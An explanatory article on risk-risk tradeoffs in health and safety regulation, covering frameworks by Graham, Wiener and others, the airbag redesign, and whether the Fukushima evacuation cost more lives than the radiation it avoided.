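# Risk-Risk Tradeoffs and the Harms That Safety Measures Create

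## What are target risks and countervailing risks?

A risk-risk tradeoff arises when a measure against one danger creates or increases another. Chlorine in drinking water kills the microbes that cause cholera but may cause some cancers, so a town that lowers the dose to prevent cancer puts its people at greater risk of infection. The *target risk* is the danger that a measure is meant to reduce, and the *countervailing risk* is the danger that it adds. The field developed around American health, safety and environmental regulation from about 1980. It has several names: risk-risk analysis, risk tradeoff analysis and health-health analysis, which some writers use for the whole subject and others for one small part of it.

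Physicians met the problem first. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, took medicine as his model for regulation ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). The saying that a cure can be worse than the disease is at least two thousand years old. In 1843 the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr. published an early investigation of puerperal fever, a potentially fatal infection of childbirth that was common because doctors did not usually wash their hands before a delivery. For modern numbers Wiener turns to the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose reviewers went through more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to an injury from the care itself, and that about 14% of those injuries were fatal. Scaled up to the whole United States, that comes to over 150,000 deaths a year, though the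 victims were often elderly and already quite ill, and the study did not estimate how many years of life they lost. Few people conclude from this that hospitals should close. (Holmes came close: he said in 1860 that mankind would be better off with nearly all the medicines of his day at the bottom of the sea.)

The idea reached regulation later than medicine. In 1980, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew attention to the link between wealth and health, and others later used it to argue that an expensive safety rule could do harm by making people poorer. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) credits the economist Lester Lave with first explaining the concept of "risk-risk", in a 1981 book. One of Lave's cases was sodium nitrite, a meat preservative that is both a carcinogen and an important protection against botulism. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985)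 then sorted a larger collection of cases into rough groups: products more hazardous than the ones they replace, safety measures that are themselves harmful, dangers that move from the public to workers, people who become careless, and income lost to the cost of the rules.

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, coined the term "risk tradeoff analysis" and gave the definitions that later writers quote. A target risk is "the risk that is the primary focus of risk-reduction efforts". A countervailing risk is "the chance of an adverse outcome" from some activity whose "ostensible purpose is to reduce the target risk". (Rascoff and Revesz say "ancillary risk" for the same thing.)

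The labels depend on what the decision-maker is trying to do. For an engineer who adds chlorine to water, infection is the target risk and cancer is the countervailing risk. For a regulator who wants less chlorine, the labels are reversed. A motorway that kills pedestrians does not create a countervailing risk in this sense, because it was not built to make people safer. A countervailing risk can be very small. Whipple acknowledged that a seat belt will occasionally make an accident worse, but said most people would still think it stupid to ban seat belts for that reason.

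### Same risk or different, same people or different

Graham and Wiener sorted tradeoffs into four categories, based on whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | **Risk offset:** asbestos removal releases fibres onto the building's own occupants | **Risk substitution:** people who drink water with less chlorine face infection in place of cancer |
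| **Different people** | **Risk transfer:** removal workers breathe the fibres in place of the occupants | **Risk transformation:** people die in crashes of smaller, more efficient cars in place of climate harm to others |

The entries only illustrate the cells. Whether each harm occurred, and on what scale, is a separate question with its own evidence.

The decision is harder in some cells than in others. With an offset, an analyst can compare the same quantity before and after, such as the number of fibres in the same people's lungs. Risk substitution requires judging how bad one harm is compared with another, such as a case of cancer with a case of cholera. In a risk transfer, the risk is measured in the same units but falls on different people, so a gain in total safety may increase the danger to somebody who had no say in the decision.

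Whipple cites a 1981 study by Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani of nine systems for cutting the radioactive liquids and gases that French nuclear plants release in normal operation. In eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received a larger dose of radiation than the public was spared, and in two of them the ratio was 400 to 1. Whipple did not think the doses alone determined whether the systems were worthwhile, since workers know more about the risk than the public does, agree to it and are paid for it. But a planner who looks only at the public's dose will miss the tradeoff between protecting the public and exposing workers.

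Risk transformation has both difficulties at once, different harms and different victims.

One measure can fall into several cells. Asbestos removal appears in two, and so do fuel economy standards, according to Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book. An efficient car is cheaper to run, so its owner drives more and uses up part of the fuel saving, which is an offset. The standards also push manufacturers towards smaller cars, which the book argues protect people less well in a crash.

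### How long is the causal chain?

Rascoff and Revesz preferred to sort tradeoffs by how the harm comes about, particularly by how many steps separate the rule from the injury.

In a *direct* tradeoff, few if any steps separate the measure from the harm it causes. The measure may itself be dangerous. In the early 1970s, American regulators had manufacturers treat children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris, and about five years later scientists began to worry that children were absorbing a carcinogen through their skin. Or the measure may remove a protection, as a ban on sodium nitrite would.

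A *substitution effect* occurs only when people switch to something else. After the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate as a possible carcinogen, consumers turned to saccharin, which then came under suspicion too. Whipple points out that saccharin seemed more dangerous than cyclamate in high-dose animal tests, and that Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate because of those tests.

In the *lulling effect*, people take less care because they feel protected. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant medicine caps had led parents to stop keeping bottles out of reach. The last mechanism is the *health-health tradeoff*, in which the cost of a rule leaves people with less income, and people with less income tend to be less healthy.

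Both schemes use the word "substitution," but they define it differently. The switch from cyclamate to saccharin is a substitution effect for Rascoff and Revesz, because consumers changed products. In Graham and Wiener's table it is a risk offset, because the same people faced the same kind of danger before and after.

Rascoff and Revesz call the causal link in direct tradeoffs "robust" and the link in the other three somewhat more tenuous. Each step in a causal chain is a claim that could be false, so longer chains are less certain. To show that Tris was a hazard, a toxicologist has to establish that the chemical passes through a child's skin and that the dose can cause cancer. To show that medicine caps did net harm by lulling parents, someone has to establish that parents noticed the caps, overrated them, and became careless as a result, and that this carelessness poisoned more children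 than the caps saved. If each of those four steps independently has an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 41% chance of being right, even though every step sounds plausible.

A longer causal chain also allows more other causes to affect the outcome. Wiener describes this problem in hospitals, where a patient who gets worse after treatment may have got worse for other reasons, since the sickest patients are the most fragile and often receive the riskiest treatments. Even with a medical record for every patient, the Harvard reviewers needed careful protocols to tell the effects of care from the effects of disease. Nobody keeps comparable records of why drivers choose one car over another.

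Wiener warns that in a complicated system, an effect several steps away can be larger than the immediate one. The analyst can't tell whether the next step is worth studying without some idea of its size, and she has to study it to get that idea. Wiener advises investigating for as long as the harm from likely mistakes due to ignorance outweighs the burden of investigating, but he admits that no formula gives an exact stopping point.

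Scholars also disagree about whether health-health tradeoffs belong on the list. Wiener thinks they do not, and again uses a hospital analogy. Triage determines which patients get scarce care, whereas iatrogenic injury is harm caused by the care itself, and would occur even if care were free and unlimited. Similarly, a rule that costs nothing can still have a countervailing risk. Draught-proofing a house, for example, saves money but may trap polluted air indoors. Graham and Wiener's book had made the related point that any government spending can leave people poorer, so the effect is not unique to safety rules. Rascoff and Revesz reply that direct side effects are not unique to safety rules either.

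That reply seems fair about the label, but Wiener's separation has a practical use. He describes health-health analysis as the cost side of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, expressed as risk instead of money. An analyst who has already counted a rule's cost in dollars and then adds the deaths that the cost might cause may count the same loss twice.

### The net effect

For Wiener the basic decision is a subtraction: take the fall in the target risk and deduct the rise in the countervailing risk. Rascoff and Revesz add a third term, the *ancillary benefit*, which is a reduction in some other danger that the measure brings about without aiming at it. American regulators tightened the limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust in order to clean the air, and the change also cut the number of people who died of exhaust fumes in accidents and suicides. (That analysts habitually leave such benefits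 out is the main charge in their article.) With all three terms the sum is:

*Net effect = target risk removed − countervailing risk added + ancillary benefits*

Airbags are a simple example, leaving aside any ancillary benefits. According to 1997 US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, a net gain of 1,481 lives. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132. That is one death for every 79 lives saved on the driver's side, and one for every five on the passenger's side. The driver's airbag is a risk offset, but the passenger's airbag looks more like a risk transfer from adults to children, which the net figure doesn't show.

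In the sum, "added" means added to whatever would have happened otherwise. Wiener gives the example of workers who remove asbestos or clean up toxic waste. Most of them would otherwise be doing another job with its own dangers, so the countervailing risk of the clean-up is only the amount by which it raises their risk of injury at work.

A measure is not justified just because it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose one rule prevents 100 deaths and causes 30, while an alternative prevents 90 and causes 5. The first saves 70 lives on balance and the alternative saves 85, so the alternative is better even though it reduces the target risk less. Even a modest countervailing risk can therefore change which option is best. It can also make a measure a net loss once the analyst subtracts the money and effort the measure requires, as Wiener thinks analysts should.

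Wiener rejects two simpler rules on the same grounds. "First, do no harm", taken literally, would forbid nearly every effective drug. The other rule is the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 advice that agencies neglect many side effects and leave them to other agencies. Wiener answers that many people have no agency looking after them.

Wiener makes a similar objection to the *precautionary principle*, the principle that decision-makers should act against a possible serious danger without waiting for scientific proof of it. He argues that it leaves out the dangers of acting. A regulator who assumes the worst about the target risk and does not look for side effects may increase the total risk. The objection does not apply to a version of the principle that requires as much caution about the remedy as about the target risk, although Wiener also doubts that overestimating every risk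 is a good basis for policy.

Wiener called it "almost sure" that the previous three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm overall. He conceded that this is hard to test, because the data on health and the environment are incomplete and nobody can observe how the country would have fared without the rules. Thirteen years earlier, Whipple had written that many if not most safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk, and that no one knew how common such shifts were.

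Wiener was equally careful about his own examples, which ranged from airbags and asbestos to police chases and prison sentences. He listed them to show how widely the problem occurs, without vouching for any particular one. He wrote that some of the claims were no doubt exaggerated and that each needed careful empirical study, and later in the article he called the whole list conjectural.

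## How are the two risks compared, and why is one often overlooked?

The airbag figures give the net effect of one kind of airbag. A regulator choosing between designs also needs to know what the others could achieve. Graham and Wiener proposed a diagram for this, the *risk protection frontier*, adapted from the curve economists draw to show the combinations of goods a country can produce with its resources.

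One axis of the diagram measures protection against the target risk, and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. Each possible design is a point. Some designs are wasteful because another design does better on one risk and no worse on the other. The remaining designs form a downward-sloping curve called the frontier. Moving along it increases protection against one risk and reduces protection against the other.

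### Airbags on the frontier

For a passenger-side airbag, the target risk is that an adult dies in a frontal crash, and the countervailing risk is that the bag kills a child. The bag's force both protects the adult and endangers the child. The bag must fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before the passenger starts to fly forward, so it bursts out at high pressure. American carmakers built the first generation to stop a large adult without a seat belt, because fewer than 15% of people wore belts in the early 1980s. The danger is greatest for anyone within two or three inches of the cover when it opens. An unbelted child slides into that space when the driver brakes, and a baby in a rear-facing seat is always close to the cover.

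Wiener marks three points on the diagram. Point A is the powerful bag. Point B is a weaker bag, which kills fewer children but saves fewer adults, so moving from A to B stays on the frontier. Point C is a "smart" bag that senses the occupant and adjusts its force. It lies outside the old frontier because fewer children die and more adults survive. Graham and Wiener call a change that reduces both risks *risk-superior*.

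Point A represents 164 passengers saved and 32 killed. Wiener says all 32 were children, but *The Safety Problem*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 31 children and a 98-year-old woman. NHTSA estimated that if every car and light truck had these air bags, they would save 714 passengers a year and kill 128 children.

Carmakers moved towards point B with their 1998 and 1999 models. NHTSA expected weaker bags to cut the number of children killed by airbags by 44%. It also feared up to 16% more deaths among unbelted adults, who might punch through a weaker bag and hit the structure behind it. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, compared the old and new bags using crash records up to 2004. Deaths of children from airbags in low-speed crashes were 83% lower with the new bags, and a child in the front seat was 45% less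 likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind. The risk to drivers stayed the same. The risk to adult and teenage passengers was 5% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

So the expected loss of adult lives did not appear. Either the powerful bags had never been on the frontier, or the frontier had moved. The second explanation is probably part of it, since some manufacturers also changed how the bags folded, how far they reached and where they sat. An engineer who assumed that point A was on the frontier would have been too pessimistic, expecting some adults to die for each child saved.

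The crash data cannot rule out a smaller loss, though. Kahane's margin of error for drivers ran from a 5% fall in deaths to a 4% rise. Frontal crashes killed 13,437 American drivers in 1994, so a 4% rise would mean more than 500 extra deaths a year, about four times the number of children that NHTSA expected the old bags to kill each year. The best estimate is no change, but a loss large enough to cancel the gain could go undetected in these data.

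The sensing bags of point C reached new cars from 2003, and the law required them in all new vehicles by September 2006. Parents could also protect children without any new technology by putting them in the back seat. Airbags in the older cars killed 887 children per billion vehicle-years between 1990 and 1997. The redesigned bags killed 62 per billion vehicle-years between 1998 and 2003, and Kahane credits the drop to the softer bags together with changes in where and how children sat. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, counts moving children to the back seat and installing sensing bags together as a risk-superior move.

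Later totals show that frontal airbags have saved far more people than they have killed. *Airbags*, a page by Mueller, an engineer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives 70,059 lives saved through 2019. The bags caused more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998.

Even improved safety technologies involve tradeoffs. Wiener cites the surgeon Joseph Lister, who reported in 1870 that antiseptics had cut deaths from infection after amputation at one hospital from 45% to 15%. The chemicals also damaged patients' tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones. Airbags also came to pose a new danger. Mueller puts the number of confirmed American deaths linked to faulty airbags from one supplier, Takata, at 23.

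### Deaths, years or money

The frontier shows the available options. To choose among them, somebody has to decide how much one harm counts against the other.

The simplest way to compare the two risks is to count deaths. Wiener points out that this makes the passenger airbag look better than it is, because a child who dies loses more years of life than an adult does. If, for illustration, each of the 164 people saved gained 35 years and each of the 31 children killed lost 70, the bags saved 5,740 years of life and took away 2,170. The ratio of benefit to harm drops from about five to one to less than three to one, but the bags still save more years than they take away.

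In other cases, the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a safety measure costs $900 million, prevents 100 deaths among people aged 75, who would each live another ten years, and kills 12 children, who would each have lived another 70. A *quality-adjusted life-year* weights each year of life by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. The older people score 0.7 and the children score 1. For the money row, the analyst values every death at $10 million.

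| Yardstick | Gain | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 12 | +88 |
| Life-years | 1,000 | 840 | +160 |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 700 | 840 | −140 |
| Money | $1,000 million | $120 million in deaths, $900 million in costs | −$20 million |

The same facts support the measure under two yardsticks and count against it under two. Each yardstick involves a moral judgment. When deaths are counted, a death that takes away ten years of life has the same weight as one that takes away 70. Adjusting for quality of life gives less credit for saving someone who is already ill, which many people find unfair. Converting the effects to money lets the analyst include the cost of the measure, but she still has to decide whether to put the price on a death or on a year of life.

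People also care about the kind of death. Wiener cites a survey in which people preferred death by sudden injury to death by cancer by a factor of about two when the odds were equal. A planner who took that literally would accept up to two fatal accidents among clean-up workers for each cancer death prevented among the neighbours. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, adds that people consider whether a risk is involuntary, especially dreaded, unfairly shared or potentially catastrophic, and whether it falls on future generations. These questions matter for airbags. Of the 714 passengers whom NHTSA expected the bags to save each year, 491 would not have been wearing a seat belt, whereas the children had little say in where they sat.

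### Baselines and cautious estimates

Even when analysts agree on how to measure the two risks, the comparison goes wrong if they count a clean-up worker's whole risk of injury instead of the increase over the risk in the job the worker would otherwise have held. Suppose that cleaning a site takes 50,000 worker-years and prevents three deaths from cancer, and that the work kills 10 in every 100,000 workers a year. Five workers would die, so the clean-up looks like a mistake. But if the same workers would otherwise have held jobs that kill 8 in 100,000 a year, four of the five deaths would have happened anyway, so the clean-up adds one death and prevents three.

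NHTSA used the same crash without an airbag as the baseline when it counted airbag deaths. Its investigators included a death only if the airbag caused the injuries and the crash was mild enough to survive without it, which generally meant the vehicle's speed changed by less than 25 miles per hour.

An analyst can also bias the comparison by estimating the two risks differently. Regulators often use cautious default assumptions, such as taking the result from the most sensitive species of test animal, to avoid underestimating a danger. This caution can increase overall risk when stricter control creates another danger.

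Suppose a town could use less chlorine in its drinking water. The best estimate is that this would prevent 10 deaths from cancer and cause 30 from infection, so the town should keep its current dose. A deliberately high estimate might put the cancer deaths prevented at 100. If the town compares that number with the best estimate for infection, it will cut the dose and, by the best estimates, cause 20 more deaths than it prevents.

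Wiener thinks this double standard is typical. He quotes Howard Margolis, who complained that regulators accept the flimsiest evidence for a target risk but treat a countervailing risk as "only as serious as hard evidence can uncontrovertibly demonstrate". Someone who wants to block a rule can do the reverse, assuming the worst case for the side effect and demanding proof of the benefit. Using high estimates for both risks is fairer, but the result depends on how much each estimate was raised.

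Gayer and Viscusi (2015) argue in *Behavioral Public Choice* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also treats hypothetical exposures as if they were real. In their example, the agency wanted a toxic site made clean enough for children to eat the dirt, although the land was an unoccupied swamp. If no child ever goes there, the clean-up puts workers at risk without protecting anyone.

### Why does one risk drop out of sight?

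Using the frontier requires someone to consider both risks. Wiener notes that a single capable decision-maker who felt the full consequences of both would have no obvious reason to neglect one. He therefore looks for the cause mainly in how governments divide their work.

An agency with one mission gets little reward for preventing harm in another agency's territory. In Sunstein's example, strict safety rules make nuclear power more expensive, so utilities burn more coal, which causes acid rain. The EPA is responsible for acid rain, and the nuclear regulator is not. The agencies also tolerate very different levels of cancer risk, so an official who tries to compare two risks has no common standard.

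Wiener's best evidence for this explanation comes from hospitals. In the Harvard study, about 72% of the injuries involved no error by a physician, and the researchers traced 58% to flaws or gaps in hospital procedures. For example, a specialist might prescribe a drug without learning that the patient was allergic to it. Wiener had no comparable count for government agencies and called for one.

Airbags fit this explanation badly, because NHTSA was responsible for the safety of both adults and children. Kahane recounts that laboratory tests in the 1970s had shown that an airbag could injure someone very close to it. An official progress report in 1980 nevertheless concluded that airbags would on balance protect small children. NHTSA warned parents about rear-facing baby seats in 1991 but did not start its campaign about older children until October 1995. By the end of that year, airbags had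 killed 14 children and babies. The agency had noticed the countervailing risk but misjudged its size, and reorganising agencies would not have prevented that mistake.

Sunstein attributes overlooked risks more to selective attention than to lack of information. Officials, like everyone else, focus on one part of a complicated problem. Gayer and Viscusi agree that regulators share the public's biases, exaggerating small risks and feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Both accounts are plausible, but a general habit of mind cannot explain why an agency notices one side effect and misses another.

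Politics affects which risks receive attention. Organising a lobby takes time and money, so people who each face a small risk, or who have little influence, tend to go unheard. Sunstein adds that an interest group may support a rule because it shifts a risk, and the cost of controlling it, onto someone else.

People tend to assign blame for harms whose victims they can identify. When an airbag kills a child in a minor collision, the cause is obvious, but an adult who dies because a bag was too weak looks like any other crash victim. This bias can make a regulator worry too much about the side effect and too little about the target risk. The same happens when a regulator fears approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. Wiener sees a similar pattern in medicine, where doctors may treat too little if courts mostly punish side effects and too much if courts mostly punish failure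 to treat.

### How much analysis is enough?

Some neglect is sensible, because analysis is expensive. Wiener turns his advice on when to stop investigating into a sum of two costs, which an agency should keep as low as possible:

*Total cost = deliberation cost + error cost*

Deliberation takes staff and money, and the target risk continues to do harm while everyone waits. But a hasty decision can allow harmful side effects.

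Suppose the target risk kills 20 people a year, and studying one possible side effect would delay action by a year. If there is a 10% chance that the study would prevent a side effect that kills 500, it would save 50 lives on average, more than the 20 lost during the delay. If the chance is 2%, it would save only 10 on average, and the agency should act without the study.

The 10% is itself a guess that takes some analysis to make. Since no formula can determine when to stop analyzing, Wiener proposes institutional solutions. An agency can do a quick first assessment before it commits to a full one. Governments can assign a decision to whichever body can study side effects most cheaply. He also wants a "primary risk manager" above the agencies, like a family doctor who sends patients to specialists and keeps track of all their treatments.

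American law had already moved slightly in this direction. In a 1993 order that Wiener helped to draft, the president told agencies to count the harm a rule might do to health, safety and the environment. A 1996 law lets the EPA relax a drinking-water limit when the strictest feasible control would increase other health risks.

In his 2020 article, Wiener extends the argument from pairs of risks to a web of them. Shutdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic could reduce infection and air pollution while adding to depression and hunger. Hazards can also interact, so their joint effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Since nobody can trace every connection in advance, he wants agencies to monitor the results of a rule, including side effects, and revise it as they learn. NHTSA roughly followed this approach after the airbag deaths, moving from warnings to weaker bags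 and then to bags with sensors. But monitoring is expensive, and companies find it hard to invest when rules keep changing.

Wiener makes an exception for disasters that could end civilisation, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He thinks the case for precautions is strongest for these disasters, but he would still check whether the precautions could cause a catastrophe themselves.

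## Did the Fukushima evacuation cost more lives than it saved?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors lost their cooling and released radioactive material. The government evacuated people to protect them from radiation, which can cause cancer years later (the target risk), but some of them died because of the evacuation (the countervailing risk).

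Among frail people who left in a hurry, the Fukushima evacuation very probably killed more than it saved. The evidence about healthy adults is much more limited.

### Who left, and when

On 12 March the government ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave, along with everyone within 10 km of a second plant, Fukushima Daini. It told people 20 to 30 km away to shelter indoors, though they were free to leave. On 22 April it gave people in more distant hot spots a month to leave if they would otherwise receive an extra radiation dose of at least 20 millisieverts (mSv) in a year. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. As Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) explain in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, the 20 mSv limit is the bottom of the 20 to 100 mSv range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection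 recommends for emergencies.

The number of evacuees peaked at 164,865 in May 2012, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *ふくしま復興のあゆみ* (2026), a progress report on reconstruction. That total includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami and people who chose to leave areas outside the evacuation zones. The government began lifting the evacuation orders in April 2014. About 23,000 people still live away from home, and the most contaminated land remains closed.

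### What the official count measures

By 1 May 2026, the authorities had recognised 2,351 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture. This count covers deaths from injuries that later got worse and from illnesses brought on by the strain of life as an evacuee, if the authorities accept the disaster as the cause. It excludes people whom the earthquake or tsunami killed directly. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), a national tally that runs to the end of 2025, gives the ages of the first 2,350. Of these, 2,112 were over 65 and four were 20 or younger.

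A family applies to the municipality, and a local committee decides whether the death was disaster-related, relying on the family's testimony. Ito, Sawano and colleagues (2024) note in *Multiple relocation cases in disaster-related deaths after the Fukushima nuclear accident* that there is no national standard. One committee may therefore accept a death that another would reject, and the count probably misses people whose families never applied.

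The count also mixes the effects of the evacuation with those of the earthquake and tsunami. Ito and colleagues describe a woman in her 90s whose house was destroyed by the tsunami. She moved ten times, had a stroke and died of heart failure 606 days after the disaster. The committee attributed her death to the evacuation and stress, but she would have lost her home even without the nuclear accident.

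Comparing Fukushima with its neighbours helps to separate the effects of the nuclear accident from those of the tsunami. The tsunami killed far more people in Miyagi Prefecture, which had 9,512 confirmed direct deaths by March 2012, compared with 1,605 in Fukushima. Yet Miyagi has only 932 disaster-related deaths, far fewer than Fukushima. In Fukushima, 939 of the disaster-related deaths (40%) came more than a year after the disaster, compared with 4% in Miyagi and Iwate, the other badly hit prefecture. The most likely explanation is that the nuclear accident kept people away from home for years. Fukushima's committees may also have been readier to accept late deaths, but how much that contributed can't be determined from the tally.

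Ito and colleagues studied 520 certified deaths in Minamisoma, a city 13 to 38 km north of the plant. The average age at death was nearly 83. People had moved about three times on average, and a third had moved at least four times. That third survived an average of 367 days after the disaster, compared with 161 days for the rest. People who lived longer had more time to move, so the difference does not mean that moving helped them. The data also cannot show that repeated moves killed people, because everyone in the study had died and the researchers had no hospital records.

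The case histories suggest how displacement can kill. A woman in her 80s felt unwell but did not see a doctor, because her own doctor was not available where she had gone. A doctor found her stomach cancer late. A man in his 80s missed a check-up after cancer surgery and reached his new hospital without a referral letter.

### Deaths in hospitals and nursing homes

Researchers can avoid the certification problem by comparing death rates before and after the disaster. Yasumura (2014) did this in *Evacuation Effect on Excess Mortality among Institutionalized Elderly* for people inside the 20 km zone. The zone's seven hospitals held 1,240 people, and its 34 homes for the elderly held 1,770. Most residents of the zone got out on 13 March, but about 840 hospital patients were left behind. Twelve of these patients died while being evacuated later, and another 50 died soon afterward.

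Among the 1,770 people in homes for the elderly, deaths rose from 141 in the year before the accident to 349 in the year after. The death rate was 3.1 times the earlier rate in the first three months, 1.8 times in the next three and 1.4 times in the following six. Pneumonia was the most common cause, and Yasumura thinks that cold and poor food during the move caused much of the harm. He had no comparison group of residents who stayed, so these ratios include the effects of the earthquake itself.

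Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed 715 residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma. The death rate after the disaster was about 2.7 times the rate before it. This ratio varied widely between homes, from 0.77 to 2.88, though the low figure is uncertain (its margin of error ran from 0.34 to 1.76) because a single home has few residents. The distance travelled made no clear difference, which suggests that the danger lay in how the homes carried out the move.

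Murakami and colleagues compared three of these homes, with 191 residents and 184 staff, with two homes in Soma, the next city up the coast, where nobody evacuated. Their fitted death rates, adjusted for age, sex and need for care, imply that about 21% of the evacuated residents died within 90 days, compared with about 8% of residents in Soma. At pre-disaster rates, about 3% of either group would have died in that time. The death rate more than doubled even among people who stayed, so some of the rise Yasumura found would have happened without an evacuation.

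The researchers then estimated the loss of life expectancy in four scenarios. In the first, residents and staff left on 22 March, roughly as they did in reality. In the second, they left on 20 June, after the receiving homes had had time to prepare. In the other two, they stayed and received either 20 or 100 mSv in the first year. The estimates are in person-days, where one person-day is one day of life lost by one person.

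| Scenario | Lost through evacuation | Lost through radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on 22 March | 11,000 | 0.11 |
| Leave on 20 June | Unknown | 27 |
| Stay, with a dose of 20 mSv | Not estimated | 1,100 |
| Stay, with a dose of 100 mSv | Not estimated | 5,800 |

The evacuation took about 400 times as many days of life as it saved by avoiding radiation. Judging by the deaths in Soma, about 880 of the 11,000 person-days lost may be due to the shock of the disaster, but excluding them hardly changes the ratio. A woman in her 80s with low or moderate care needs lost about 53 days of life to the hurried move, and avoided losing about six minutes to radiation by leaving in March instead of June.

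That comparison is missing a lot, however, because the 27 person-days for leaving in June cover only the harm from radiation. A later move would also have killed some residents, and three months in a city short of medicines and staff might have killed others. We cannot tell how many from the homes in Soma, because they were farther from the plant and did not have to operate inside the shelter zone.

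The study also does not test the government's evacuation order. All three homes were between 20 and 30 km from the plant, where the government had told people to shelter indoors. The homes were evacuated because of fears about radiation and further trouble at the plant, and because drugs and other supplies were running out. Staying from 22 March until June would have given the residents only 0.4 mSv. The dose could have been far higher closer to the plant or under the main plume.

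Staff and residents faced very different risks. Of the 27 person-days lost to radiation by waiting until June, 26 would have fallen on the staff, who were younger and had more years in which to develop cancer. A dose of 100 mSv would reduce the life expectancy of a 20-year-old woman on the staff by about 49 days, but that of an 80-year-old woman in her care by less than a day and a half. Keeping residents in place is therefore what Graham and Wiener call a risk transformation, because it lowers the residents' risk of dying from the move and raises the staff's risk of cancer. The residents cannot stay without the staff, who could reasonably want to leave even when the residents would be safer staying.

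### How many cancer deaths did the evacuation prevent?

Nobody can identify a person who would have died of cancer without the evacuation. Analysts have to estimate the number:

*Deaths avoided = people moved × average dose avoided × risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose*

The dose avoided is the difference between what people would have received at home and what they did receive. Fukushima Prefecture estimated that 93.8% of about 467,000 residents received external doses of less than 2 mSv in the first four months. Doses were low partly because people left, and the survey covered the whole prefecture, including areas far from the plant, so the estimates don't prove that the evacuation was unnecessary.

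Estimates of the risk per unit of dose come mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For small doses, analysts often use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Murakami and colleagues used it to estimate new cases of most cancers. For deaths they used a slightly curved model, but its risks are still nearly proportional to dose at these levels. For a 20-year-old woman, five times the dose carries about 5.4 times the risk of dying of a solid cancer.

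The result for nursing homes barely depends on this assumption. If small doses are harmless, the hurried move prevented no cancer. Radiation would have to be more than 350 times as dangerous as the model assumes to outweigh the harm of moving, unless a slower evacuation would itself have killed many residents.

For the whole population, the answer depends much more on the assumptions. Suppose the evacuation spared 100,000 people aged 40 a dose of 20 mSv each. The risk estimates in Murakami and colleagues imply that this would prevent about 80 cancer deaths and save about 1,100 years of life. Suppose also that the evacuation caused half of the certified deaths in Fukushima, or about 1,175. It would then have caused nearly 15 times as many deaths as it prevented. The years of life lost would roughly equal the years saved if each victim would otherwise have lived one more year, and would be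 over three times the years saved if each would have lived three more.

The 20 mSv figure is only an illustration. The government drew its first zone by distance, so contamination varied widely within it. If the average dose avoided was 2 mSv, the benefit would be about a tenth as large. If it was 100 mSv, the benefit would be more than five times as large, and the evacuation could have saved more years of life than it lost while still causing more deaths than it prevented. If small doses carry less risk than in the model, the benefit would be smaller.

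These sums combine groups that a planner could treat separately. People aged 65 or under account for only about 10% of the certified deaths but would gain most from avoiding radiation. A dose of 100 mSv would shorten a healthy 20-year-old woman's life by about seven weeks, and 20 mSv would shorten it by nine days, so leaving is worthwhile for her if the disruption shortens her life by less than that. Murakami and colleagues did not measure how the evacuation affected the staff's health, so their study cannot show whether leaving harmed the staff more than the radiation would have.

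### Was it worth staying away for years?

Evacuating people and keeping them away for years were separate decisions. Radiation in Fukushima City, outside the evacuation zones, fell by almost half between April and September 2011, and by September 2014 it was about an eighth of its April 2011 level. Radioactive decay, weather and decontamination all lower the dose, so a month away from home avoids less radiation in the third year than in the first. The harm of displacement doesn't fall at the same rate, because people still lack their usual doctors, neighbours and work. The late deaths in Fukushima suggest that some of them die as a result.

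Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) examined long-term relocation in *J-value assessment of relocation measures*. The *J-value* is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most one could reasonably spend on the life expectancy it adds. A value above 1 means the measure costs too much. By this test, they found no support for relocating 160,000 people after Fukushima. For Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine, they could justify moving between 9% and 22% of the 335,000 people whom the authorities eventually relocated. They advised using relocation "sparingly if at all".

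Oka, an economist who also worked on the nursing-home study, reached a similar result by a different calculation. He estimated how much the evacuation, the limits on radioactive material in food and the decontamination of land cost per year of life saved. Most cost more than 100 million yen, roughly a million dollars at the time, and some cost up to a billion.

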